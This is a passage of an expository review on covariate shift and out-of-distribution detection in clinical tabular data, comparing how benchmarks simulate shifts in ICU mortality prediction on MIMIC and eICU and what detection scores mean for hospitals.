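# Covariate shift and out-of-distribution detection in clinical tabular data: do benchmark results hold when patients and care change?

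## The prediction task, the kinds of shift and how detection is scored

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of an event, such as death or readmission, from data the hospital already holds. Much of this data is tabular, with one row per patient and one column per measurement. Developers fit the model to past patients, and a hospital then applies it to new ones on the assumption that they resemble the past patients, but often they don't. Populations age, laboratories introduce new blood tests, electronic records replace paper, and a vaccine can suddenly cut deaths from a disease. These four examples come from *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations on documenting medical data.

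Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. Covariate shift is a difference in the distribution of the inputs. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector tries to tell the two apart. Researchers compare models and detectors on benchmarks, which pair a public dataset with a simulated shift.

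### Predicting death from the first 48 hours

A common task throughout this literature is to predict, from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay, whether the patient will die in hospital. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian et al., 2019) made this task a public benchmark with 17 bedside variables.

Those variables are time series, and a tabular model needs a single row. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, kept the 14 variables that both of their databases record: three blood-pressure readings, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, inspired oxygen, glucose, blood pH, and four entries from the Glasgow coma scale, a bedside score of consciousness. They cut each series into seven windows (the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%) and computed six statistics in each (minimum,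 maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements), which gives 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 columns. They filled gaps with the column mean and put all columns on a common scale. The number of measurements reflects what the staff did rather than the patient's condition, so a change in working habits alone can alter 98 of the 588 columns.

The data come from two families of public US databases. MIMIC holds the records of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the third version, which covers 2001 to 2012 and includes 38,597 adult patients with a median age of 65.8 and an in-hospital death rate of 11.5%. The tables contain vital signs recorded roughly hourly, laboratory results, drug orders, billing codes and clinical notes, with a mean of 4,579 charted observations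 per admission. The hospital used two different bedside record systems over those years, so even this single-site dataset records care in two ways. To protect privacy, the curators moved each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200, which hides the order in which patients arrived and makes gradual change hard to study.

MIMIC-IV covers the same hospital from 2008 to 2019 and partly solves that problem by labelling each patient with an approximate period of admission. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports 73,181 intensive-care stays in version 2.2, with an in-hospital death rate of 11.6%. Version 3.0 has 94,458 stays, according to *M3*, a paper about a tool for querying the database.

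eICU is broader and shorter. Philips, which sells a service for monitoring intensive-care patients remotely, archived the records of client hospitals, and Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, describe the public extract: 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III does not take part in the service, so the two databases are independent. The eICU hospitals also differ from one another in what they record; only 152 of the 208 supplied any data on drug infusions.

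Two papers that use the same database, such as eICU, can report results on quite different cohorts. Ulmer and colleagues kept adults who stayed at least 48 hours, which gave them 38,072 eICU stays and a death rate of 12.53%. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) applied much the same age and length-of-stay rules to eICU and removed patients with missing values, which left 54,826 patients and a death rate of 6.77%.

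### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for a patient's row of numbers and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for death. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) describes which patients arrive, p(y|x) their risk of death given their measurements, p(y) how common death is, and p(x|y) the recorded measurements of patients who die or survive. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any change in the joint distribution and names the special cases by which factor changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical examples of the same scheme.

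Covariate shift, in the strict sense, changes p(x) but leaves p(y|x) unchanged. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to an older population. The death rate will usually change too. If patients under 70 die at a rate of 5% and older patients at 20%, increasing the share of older patients from 30% to 60% raises overall mortality from 9.5% to 14%, even though no individual's risk has changed.

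Label shift changes p(y) but not p(x|y). For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause the same symptoms at both. If deaths rise from 10% to 20% of stays and p(x|y) stays the same, then by Bayes' rule the odds of death at every x grow by a factor of 2.25, so a 30% risk becomes 49%. A model fitted before the shift now underestimates every patient's risk, but it ranks patients as well as before, and a single correction to the baseline risk fixes its estimates.

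Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same measurements carry a different risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives an example involving EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts death in hospital after a cardiac operation. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The formula had not changed, so the rise in predicted risk means that the recorded inputs had moved towards sicker patients. Better surgery or more thorough recording of risk factors would produce this pattern, and in either case the same row of data came to imply a lower risk.

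EuroSCORE also shows that types of shift can occur together, since both p(x) and p(y|x) changed. Butler and colleagues hold that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* makes the same claim as a conjecture. One type of shift can also be mistaken for another. In a hypothetical example from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital whose input data look different. The investigators treat this as covariate shift and reweight the training data to match the new patients, which barely helps. The model fails because the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the measurements need to be recalibrated. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example from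 MIMIC-III, where staff order laboratory tests in different patterns at weekends. A mortality model trained on weekday admissions transfers better to weekend admissions if it also models when staff order tests and which ones they order.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Clinical statisticians often speak of shifts in case mix, event rate and predictor–outcome association, the terms in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. "Covariate shift" has had contradictory meanings. Among the definitions that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected, several require p(y|x) to stay fixed and one requires it to change. They chose to require that it stay fixed. Clinical OOD papers often use a looser definition. Ulmer and colleagues count a data point as OOD if p(x) differs from the training distribution, and say in a footnote that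 the condition on p(y|x) does not apply in their setting.

Under the strict definition, the relation between measurements and risk still holds, and a model goes wrong only because it learned that relation poorly for kinds of patients who were rare in the training data. Under the loose definition, the relation may also have changed, in which case more training data from the old hospital would not help.

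### Three questions that benchmarks ask

Checking whether a model still predicts well requires outcomes, which are known only after patients have died or gone home. Both the ranking of patients and the size of the predicted risk need checking, because a model can get the ranking right and the risk wrong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues on predicting acute kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. Models built on 2003 data ranked patients about as well in 2012 as at the start, but they increasingly overestimated the risk as the true rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* reports a similar result from a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient factors and death, 15 differed significantly between eras, yet a model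 tested on later patients kept its ranking ability and needed only a lower baseline. The associations had changed in ways that partly offset each other.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector assesses whether a patient is unlike the training patients. It evaluates each row separately and can do so before anyone knows the outcome.

Detecting a change in the incoming population as a whole involves a statistical test that compares a batch of patients, such as a month of admissions, with the training data. A rise in average age from 65 to 68 over thousands of admissions is notable, even though a single 68-year-old is unremarkable in intensive care.

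The answer to one of these questions may not answer the others, as two experiments by Ulmer and colleagues show. When they treated emergency admissions as the unfamiliar group, mortality prediction was clearly worse for those patients than for the general population. The models' uncertainty was barely better than guessing at identifying them, so a warning based on unfamiliarity would have missed the problem. When they tested models trained on MIMIC-III on eICU, and vice versa, the two sets of patients barely overlapped in the feature space, yet mortality prediction carried over well, so the same warning would have been a false alarm.

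*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) points out that batch tests that compare distributions without using outcomes also raise alarms on benign shifts, which are changes in the inputs that don't worsen the model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also distinguishes benign from harmful shifts, and tests its monitor on both kinds in hospital records. If p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, a method that receives only x cannot detect the change. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* therefore warns against treating matching distributions as proof that no shift has occurred.

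### Novelty scores, thresholds and AUROC

An OOD detector consists of a threshold λ and a function f that gives each patient x a novelty score. It flags the patient as OOD if f(x) ≥ λ and treats the patient as ID otherwise.

Confidence-based detectors take the score from the prediction model's own uncertainty. For a model that outputs a risk of death, a simple version uses the probability of the less likely outcome, so a predicted risk of 2% gives a novelty score of 0.02, and a predicted risk of 50% gives the maximum, 0.5. Other versions train several networks and measure how far their predictions spread. The approach takes little extra work. It assumes that unfamiliar patients will produce uncertain predictions, but neural networks often give extreme probabilities for patients far from their training data. It also gives high scores to ordinary patients whose outcomes are uncertain.

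Density- and distance-based detectors ignore the predicted outcome and score how unlikely x is under the training data, or how far it lies from that data. One such score is the distance to the k-th nearest training patient. Another is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a row and then rebuilds it; Ulmer and colleagues used one that compressed the 588 numbers to 15. Azizmalayeri and colleagues divide detectors slightly differently, into density models that learn from the inputs and "post-hoc" detectors that are applied to a trained classifier. Several of their post-hoc detectors measure distances inside the classifier, so they belong in the distance-based family.

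The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The same papers use it to score both mortality prediction and OOD detection. For mortality prediction, the positives are patients who died. The standard neural network of Ulmer and colleagues reached about 0.85 on MIMIC-III, which means it ranked a patient who died above one who survived about 85 times in 100. For OOD detection, the positives are OOD patients and the score is novelty. A detection AUROC below 0.5 means that, more often than not, an OOD patient received a lower novelty score than an ordinary one.

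AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore also report FPR@95, the false-positive rate at 95% detection. This is the share of ordinary patients that the detector flags when λ is set so that it flags 95% of the OOD patients.

Suppose novelty scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and have mean 0 for ordinary patients and mean d for OOD patients. Both measures then depend only on d. The difference between an OOD patient's score and an ordinary patient's score has mean d and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold of d − 1.645 catches 95% of OOD patients and also flags a share Φ(1.645 − d) of ordinary patients.

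| Detection AUROC | Gap d between the means | Ordinary patients flagged when 95% of OOD patients are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 93% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 43% |
| 0.97 | 2.66 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 5% |

The values 0.55 and 0.97 are realistic. On eICU, the autoencoder that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested scored 0.551 when the OOD patients differed from the training patients in ethnicity and 0.965 when they came from MIMIC-IV. The table is only a guide to scale, because real scores are not exactly normally distributed and two detectors with equal AUROC can have quite different false-alarm rates.

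Even the detector with an AUROC of 0.97 raises mostly false alarms when OOD patients are rare. If 50 of 1,000 admissions are OOD, it flags about 48 of them along with about 147 ordinary patients, so about three in four alarms are false. At an AUROC of 0.55, a detector flags about 930 people to catch the same 48, and a flagged patient is barely more likely to be OOD than the average admission. A hospital also cannot tune its threshold on OOD patients it has not yet seen. It would more likely fix the false alarm rate, for instance at 5% of known patients, and accept whatever detection rate follows. In the example with normally distributed scores, that rate is about 84% at an AUROC of 0.97 and about 7% at 0.55.

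A shift is much easier to detect in a batch of patients than in a single patient. A gap of 0.18 standard deviations is far too small to judge one patient by, but the average score of 1,000 patients has a standard error of only 0.03 standard deviations, so the same gap would be more than five standard errors.

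## How benchmarks simulate a shift

How far unfamiliar patients lie from ordinary ones in a benchmark depends on how the benchmark creates the unfamiliar ones. Some benchmarks corrupt the records of ordinary patients, for instance by multiplying every heart rate by ten. Others leave the records alone and change which patients appear in the test set. The table lists the common methods, with "risk at a given x" meaning p(y|x).

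| Recipe | What the researchers do | Correlations between features | Risk at a given x | Outcome rate | Clinical event it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Add random error to some columns of some patients | Weaker | Blurred | Same | A less precise sensor or assay |
| Scaling one feature | Multiply one column by 10 to 10,000 | Same coefficients, but related columns contradict each other | Different | Same | A unit or typing error |
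| Swapping features | Exchange the values of two columns | Different for those two columns | Different | Same | Software that files two results under each other's names |
| Removing features | Replace a column with its training average | Lost for that column | Same for the remaining columns | Same | A test the hospital stops ordering |
| Biased resampling by features | Draw some kinds of patient more often | Different, because the mix differs | Same | Usually different | An ageing population |
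| Withholding a group | Train without one patient group, then test on it | Real | The group's own | The group's own | A ward that takes in a new kind of patient |
| Substituting another database | Test on another hospital's records | Real | The other hospital's own | The other hospital's own | Use of the model at a new hospital |

### Corrupting the records of ordinary patients

The practice of simulating shifts comes from general machine learning. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) altered the inputs and the mix of outcomes in several datasets, varied the strength of the change and the share of data affected, and compared how well statistical tests detected the change. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) gives a typical version for tabular data, adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to half or all of the rows and half or all of the features.

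Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether models become less confident as their inputs deteriorate in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted photographs in 16 ways, at five intensities each. For tabular data, they used 37 million online advertisements, with 13 numerical and 26 categorical columns, and had models predict whether someone clicks. They replaced each category with a random one at a set probability, which they raised in steps, as a coarse imitation of the way category codes appear and disappear over time. Across their datasets, accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell as the shift grew, whatever the method. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, held up best on the advertisements at most levels of corruption.

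Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, doubted that researchers can learn much about medicine from random flips in one dataset. They argued that body functions interact and care protocols change, so a new patient group will probably show new combinations of features. In their tests on MIMIC-III, ensembles were poor at flagging unfamiliar patients, and an autoencoder did better.

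They did keep one corruption test, to imitate faulty sensors, software bugs and typing errors. They multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10 or 1,000 for every test patient, and averaged the results over 30 such features. Ulmer and colleagues repeated the test with 100 features and factors up to 10,000, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues adopted it with factors of 10, 100 and 1,000.

Scaling one column does not closely imitate a faulty sensor. In Ulmer and colleagues' table, each of the 14 bedside variables supplies 42 columns. A monitor that reported ten times the true heart rate would multiply the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation by ten in all seven time windows. That would change 28 columns and leave the other 14 (skew and number of measurements) as they were. Scaling a single column can instead create a record that no monitor could produce, with a maximum heart rate of 1,100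 over the whole record but about 110 in both the first and second halves.

Real changes in equipment are also much milder. Kreuter, Tull and colleagues (2023), in *Dis-AE*, compared full blood counts from different analysers. In one study of blood donors, two machines of the same model gave clearly different distributions. Cambridge University Hospitals gradually replaced its analysers during 2021 and 2022, and the machines' distributions of red cell width (how much red blood cells vary in size) differed with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.42. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and a value of 0.42 corresponds to two normal distributions of equal spread whose means lie about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Part of the Cambridge gap may come from the patients rather than the machines. Kreuter and colleagues modelled synthetic shifts on such differences,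 including transformations of the form ax + b, which stretch and offset a feature as a differently calibrated machine would.

Corruption also breaks the strict definition of covariate shift, which requires p(y|x), the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, to stay the same. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is normally around 1 mg/dL, and a reading of 10 usually means kidney failure. After a tenfold unit error, a reading of 10 belongs to a patient with healthy kidneys, so the risk at that reading has changed. Ovadia and colleagues call their corruptions covariate shift, which fits photographs well enough because a blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that in tables it is hard to ensure that the outcome stays the same when the inputs are altered. The survey also describes changes in p(y|x)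 as prevalent in tabular data, and suggests that this is because tables often omit variables that matter.

Removing a feature is closer to something hospitals do. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 public datasets, one of them on heart disease with 918 patients and 11 features. They trained each model on all features, then at test time replaced the values of some features with the training average or the most common category. They avoided arbitrary fillers such as zeros because those would add an artificial shift of their own. They removed single features, then growing sets ordered by correlation with the outcome (strongest first and weakest first), and finally random sets.

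On the datasets with two possible outcomes, removing 20% of the features reduced the accuracy of LightGBM, a widely used tree-based model, by 6.5%, and removing 60% reduced it by 25%. CatBoost, another tree-based model, lost 3.5% and 15.5%. The loss grew roughly in line with the summed correlations between the removed features and the outcome (a correlation of 0.74), and removing weakly related features sometimes improved accuracy. Robustness rankings can mislead here because some models performed poorly even with every feature present. NODE, a neural network, lost only 6% of its accuracy at 60% removal, but it ranked 22nd of 24 models before any features were removed.

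Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare feature removal with other types of shift. In hospitals, staff order many tests because they are worried about a patient, so a missing result carries information. The benchmark does not reproduce this pattern, because it deletes a column regardless of the patient.

### Changing which patients appear

Of the recipes in the table, only resampling by features guarantees covariate shift in the strict sense. Suppose p₀(x, y) is the original distribution and a researcher gives each patient a weight b(x) that depends on the features alone. The new distributions are

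p(x, y) = b(x) p₀(x, y) / Z and p(x) = b(x) p₀(x) / Z,

where Z makes the total equal 1. Dividing the first by the second cancels b(x) and Z and leaves p(y|x) = p₀(y|x). *TAFFY* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, uses the weight b(x) = exp(−τ‖x − μ‖), where μ is a random point within the range of the standardised features and τ sets the strength. With τ = 1, a patient at distance 1 from μ is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to enter the sample as a patient at distance 3. A variant picks a separate centre for each outcome and holds the outcome rate fixed. In that case p(x|y) changes, and p(y|x) generally changes with it.

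Withholding a group of patients from training simulates a shift using real patients and their real outcomes. Meijerink and colleagues left out everyone with a particular diagnosis to represent a ward that begins to receive a disease it has not treated before. Leaving out an ethnic group or one sex represents training data that lacked those patients. Leaving out planned or emergency admissions represents a reorganisation, such as a hospital starting to send patients to intensive care after a type of surgery, when they used to go to another ward. The diagnosis codes are recorded at the end of the stay and the model does not receive them, so a detector has to recognise the disease from its effect on bedside measurements.

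Removing a group completely from the training data is the artificial part of this method. Few hospitals would train a model on records with no women or no emergency admissions. More often, a group makes up a few per cent of the data, and the model learns something about it, but badly.

Substituting another database introduces every difference between the two sets of records at once, including patients, equipment, working habits and data extraction. Azizmalayeri and colleagues treat a substituted database as far-OOD and a withheld group as near-OOD. They also had to restrict the comparison to variables that both databases record, which removes one of the most obvious differences between hospitals. A detector that succeeds on this test can distinguish records from the two databases, but its score does not show which differences it used.

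*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines real inputs from different eICU hospitals with simulated outcomes. Because the researchers simulated the outcomes, they knew a model's true error at each hospital and could check methods that estimate it. One hospital, whose patients were close to the average in their demographics, served as the case without covariate shift. The researchers used real inputs because they considered real covariate shifts more complex and harder to handle than simulated ones.

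### Scaling against a new patient group: a constructed case

A small calculation shows how much the choice of simulation method can matter. Suppose each patient has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A simple distance-based detector scores a patient by the squared distance from the mean, S = x₁² + … + x₁₀₀². Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so for ordinary patients S has mean 100 and variance 200.

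Now multiply the first feature by 10. Its term becomes 100z², where z is the original value, and the other 99 terms stay as they were. Take a random ordinary patient's score and subtract those 99 terms. The difference has mean 1 and variance 200 + 198 = 398, a standard deviation of 19.95, and is close to normal. The corrupted patient therefore scores higher than the ordinary one with probability

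Φ((100z² − 1) / 19.95).

The probability that a patient outscores an ordinary patient is 0.50 at z = 0.1, 0.66 at z = 0.3, 0.89 at z = 0.5 and above 0.99 from z = 0.7 upwards. About 48% of patients have a z beyond ±0.7 and outscore an ordinary patient almost every time. The other 52% do so about 71% of the time, so the detection AUROC is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.71 ≈ 0.85.

A new patient group might instead differ by 0.1 standard deviations on every feature. The distance between the two group means is then √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. The new group's scores have mean 101 and variance 204, so the difference between a new patient's score and an ordinary patient's score has mean 1 and variance 404, or a standard deviation of 20.1. The AUROC is Φ(1/20.1) = Φ(0.05) ≈ 0.52, which is barely better than guessing.

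Much of the failure comes from the detector. The best possible detector would know both groups and measure patients only along the line that joins the two means. The gap along that line is d = 1, which gives an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76. A hospital cannot build this detector in advance, because it would need examples of patients it has not yet seen. The simple detector uses every direction, and the random variation in its 100 squared terms is much larger than a difference of 1. A new group would have to differ by about 0.48 standard deviations on every feature for the simple detector to reach an AUROC of 0.85.

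The same method gives approximate figures for the other recipes:

| Change to the patient's row | Mean score S | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One feature multiplied by 10 | 199 | 0.85 |
| One feature multiplied by 1,000 | about 1,000,000 | 0.999 |
| One feature raised by 1.1 standard deviations | 101.2 | 0.52 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.5 on one feature | 100.25 | 0.50 |
| The same noise on all 100 features | 125 | 0.87 |
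| Two features swapped | 100 | 0.50 |
| 20 features replaced by their averages | 80 | 0.15 |
| New group, 0.1 standard deviations away on each feature | 101 | 0.52 |

The shift in the third row is about as large as the difference between the Cambridge blood analysers, and this detector would miss it in a single patient. Mild noise on every feature is about as easy to detect as a tenfold error in one feature, although each noisy value looks unremarkable on its own.

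Swapping two features doesn't change S, because the same squares are added in a different order. In this example the distribution of x also stays the same, so no detector that receives only x could detect the swap, but a prediction model that gives the two features different weights would now make wrong predictions for patients. Real features are correlated, so swapping them does change the distribution of x. The row for missing features is the most problematic for hospitals. Filling in a missing measurement with the average adds nothing to the distance, so a patient with a fifth of the measurements missing looks more typical than one with a complete record.

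Independence is the least realistic assumption here, and it hides how real groups tend to differ. Ulmer and colleagues write that a change in the patient population appears as a "new configuration of covariates". Systolic and diastolic blood pressure, for example, usually rise and fall together, but in older people with stiff arteries systolic pressure can be high while diastolic pressure is low. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9. One patient is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, and another is 1.5 above on systolic and 1.5 below on diastolic. Both patients' squared distance from the mean is 4.5. Once the distance takes the correlation into account (the Mahalanobis distance), its square is 2.4 for the first patient and 45 for the second, because the second patient's combination of values is rare even though each value is ordinary.

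Scaling mostly creates values that no patient has. After a tenfold error, some rows are still plausible, because the 24% of patients who start within 0.3 standard deviations of the average stay within three. At a factor of 1,000, almost no rows stay in that range. A hospital could catch most of the implausible rows with a rule that rejects a heart rate above 300, without any model of the patient population. A high score on the scaling test is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice the patient with the unusual pair of blood pressures.

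### Induced shifts across US regions

The same question arises for methods that try to make the prediction model itself robust. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours for 30,680 eICU patients, of whom 11.48% died. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the hourly measurements in sequence, on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast. They validated it on a small group from hospitals without a recorded region and tested it on the South, whose demographics looked most distinct.

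They compared eight training algorithms. One was plain training, which minimises the average error over all training patients pooled together. The other seven use the division into regions:

- GroupDRO minimises the error in the worst region.
- IRM looks for an internal representation for which the same classifier is best in every region.
- VREx and RVP penalise differences in error between regions.
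- IGA tries to make the outcome independent of the region once the representation is known.
- CORAL matches the means and covariances of the network's internal features across regions.
- MLDG adapts a technique from meta-learning, in which a model practises adapting to new tasks.

Before inducing any shift, Zhang and colleagues measured the real gap between regions and found none. When tested on southern patients, a model trained in the standard way on the other regions reached a mortality AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.852 for a model trained only on southern patients and 0.878 for one trained on all regions. The seven alternative algorithms scored between 0.856 and 0.876. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not out-of-distribution, so the unmodified data could not show whether the algorithms work. They also found that pushing the model harder towards invariance across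 regions could lower its performance.

They then induced three kinds of shift. The first adds a column that copies the outcome but flips some of the copies. The flip probability was 0.9 in the South, so the column was wrong for nine patients in ten, and 0.5 in the validation group, which makes the column useless. In the three training regions, the probabilities were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the most extreme setting, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the next, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in the last. A model that learns to rely on the column during training will therefore make systematic errors in the South.

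The second shift adds noise to the patient's admission weight. The noise has a mean of +λ for patients who die and −λ for those who survive, with a standard deviation of 0.5. λ is positive or zero in the training regions and −1 in the South. Zhang and colleagues compare this to places where sicker patients show more extreme values of a feature.

The third shift drops patients according to sex and outcome until the death rates for men and women reach chosen values. In the Midwest, the rates were 80% for men and 5% for women, while in the South they were 10% and 50%. If men in the Midwest originally died at the region's overall rate of 9.43%, reaching 80% means discarding about 97% of the men who survived. Unlike resampling by features alone, selecting patients by outcome changes p(y|x). The other two shifts change it as well.

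The table gives mortality AUROC in the South, with model settings chosen using patients from the training regions. The middle column shows the best of seven results, picked after seeing all seven, which makes the alternatives look better than they are.

| Induced shift | Plain training | Best of the seven alternatives | Model trained on the South |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.852 |
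| Flipped outcome, training flips 0 to 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.963 |
| Flipped outcome, training flips 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.963 |
| Flipped outcome, training flips 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.963 |
| Noise on weight, training λ of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 | 0.388 | 0.440 | 0.959 |
| Noise on weight, training λ of 0, 1 and 2 | 0.556 | 0.655 | 0.959 |
| Selection by sex and outcome, sex hidden from the model | 0.766 | 0.782 | 0.886 |
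| Selection by sex and outcome, sex given to the model | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.896 |

The alternatives to plain training helped noticeably only where the false signal in the misleading column was strong enough to push plain training towards or below chance. Even then, they scored far below the 0.879 of a model trained without that column. On the shift by sex and outcome, none of them consistently beat plain training.

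Other choices mattered more than the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues picked model settings on the validation group, where the copied outcome carries no information, plain training in the most extreme case rose from 0.305 to 0.678, a larger gain than any of the seven algorithms gave. The 0.678 varied considerably between runs (standard deviation 0.087), and IRM reached 0.733 under the same conditions. Training regions that differed more from one another also helped, as the two rows for noise on weight show. A hospital group would need validation data from a site similar to the eventual one. Jeanselme and colleagues note that eICU is a rare public dataset with records from many institutions.

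Zhang and colleagues ran the same algorithms on chest X-rays, where the real gap was large. A pneumonia classifier trained on two US datasets had an AUROC of 0.718 at a hospital outside the United States, compared with 0.841 for one trained on that hospital's own images. No algorithm consistently outperformed plain training there. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the induced shifts are easier to correct because a model only has to learn to ignore one variable, whereas the misleading signals in real data are subtler and harder to isolate. In almost all their experiments, a model trained on the test site's own data did better than any algorithm. Many hospitals have this option, but benchmarks of this kind usually leave it out.

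## The 2020 test on MIMIC-III and eICU

Ulmer and colleagues applied three of these recipes to predicting death in hospital. They scaled one feature, withheld patient groups and substituted another database, and each time checked whether a model's uncertainty rose for the unfamiliar patients. They doubted that robustness to artificial corruption would make a model reliable in a hospital, so medical professionals helped them choose which groups to withhold.

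They applied their age and length-of-stay rules to the 61,532 stays in MIMIC-III and discarded stays with no data in the first 48 hours and admissions with several transfers between units. This left 21,139 stays by 18,094 patients, with a death rate of 13.23%. The same rules gave the 38,072 stays in eICU. Each stay became a row of 588 columns. Meijerink and colleagues had used 714 columns for the same MIMIC-III stays because they kept all 17 variables of the public benchmark. In each database, 70% of the stays were used for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

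### Models and uncertainty measures

Three of the models gave one predicted risk per patient: a logistic regression, a small neural network, and the same network with its probabilities recalibrated on the validation set. The network had one hidden layer, with 30 ReLU units for MIMIC-III and 75 for eICU. ReLUs pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

The other five give several predictions per patient. MC dropout repeats the prediction with different random units switched off. Bayes-by-backprop learns a distribution for each network weight and draws from it. A plain ensemble trains several networks from different random starting points, and a bootstrapped ensemble also gives each network a different resample of the data. An anchored ensemble draws a random set of weights for each network and adds a penalty when the network's weights move away from that set, which keeps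 the networks different from one another.

Suppose one patient receives the predicted risks p₁ to p_K, with mean p̄. Ulmer and colleagues turned these into novelty scores in four ways, of which a single network allows only the first two:

- one minus the probability of the likelier outcome, 1 − max(p̄, 1 − p̄)
- the entropy of the mean, H(p̄) = −p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄), which is highest at a risk of 50%
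- the standard deviation of the predicted risks
- the mutual information, H(p̄) minus the average of the separate entropies H(p_k)

Mutual information is meant to measure only the disagreement between the networks. If five networks all predict a risk of 50%, the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 but the mutual information is zero. If three predict a risk of 100% and two predict 0%, both measures are about 0.67.

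For comparison, Ulmer and colleagues trained the autoencoder described earlier and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), two density models that ignore the outcome. PPCA fits a normal distribution whose main variation lies along 15 directions and scores each patient by how improbable their row of data is under that distribution.

The table gives the mortality AUROC for each predictor, first on patients from its own database and then on patients from the other one.

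| Model | MIMIC-III | eICU | Trained on MIMIC-III, tested on eICU | Trained on eICU, tested on MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.823 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Neural network | 0.847 | 0.842 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Recalibrated network | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| MC dropout | 0.849 | 0.844 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Bayes-by-backprop | 0.628 | 0.611 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
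| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.837 | 0.832 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Bayes-by-backprop never learned the task properly, even after an extensive search for better settings. The other seven models predict about equally well, so predictive performance alone gives a hospital no reason to prefer any of the neural networks.

### Scaling one feature

Ulmer and colleagues ran the scaling test on 100 randomly chosen columns at each factor, from 10 to 10,000. For each column and factor, they measured how well the novelty scores separated the corrupted rows from the originals, then averaged the results over the columns.

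For most models, the detection AUROC fell far below 0.5 as the factor grew, whichever uncertainty measure they used, whereas a useful score should separate the two sets better. A hospital that relied on these scores would have trusted the corrupted record more than the correct one. The results on the two databases were similar. The autoencoder, PPCA, the anchored ensemble and Bayes-by-backprop did not show this decline.

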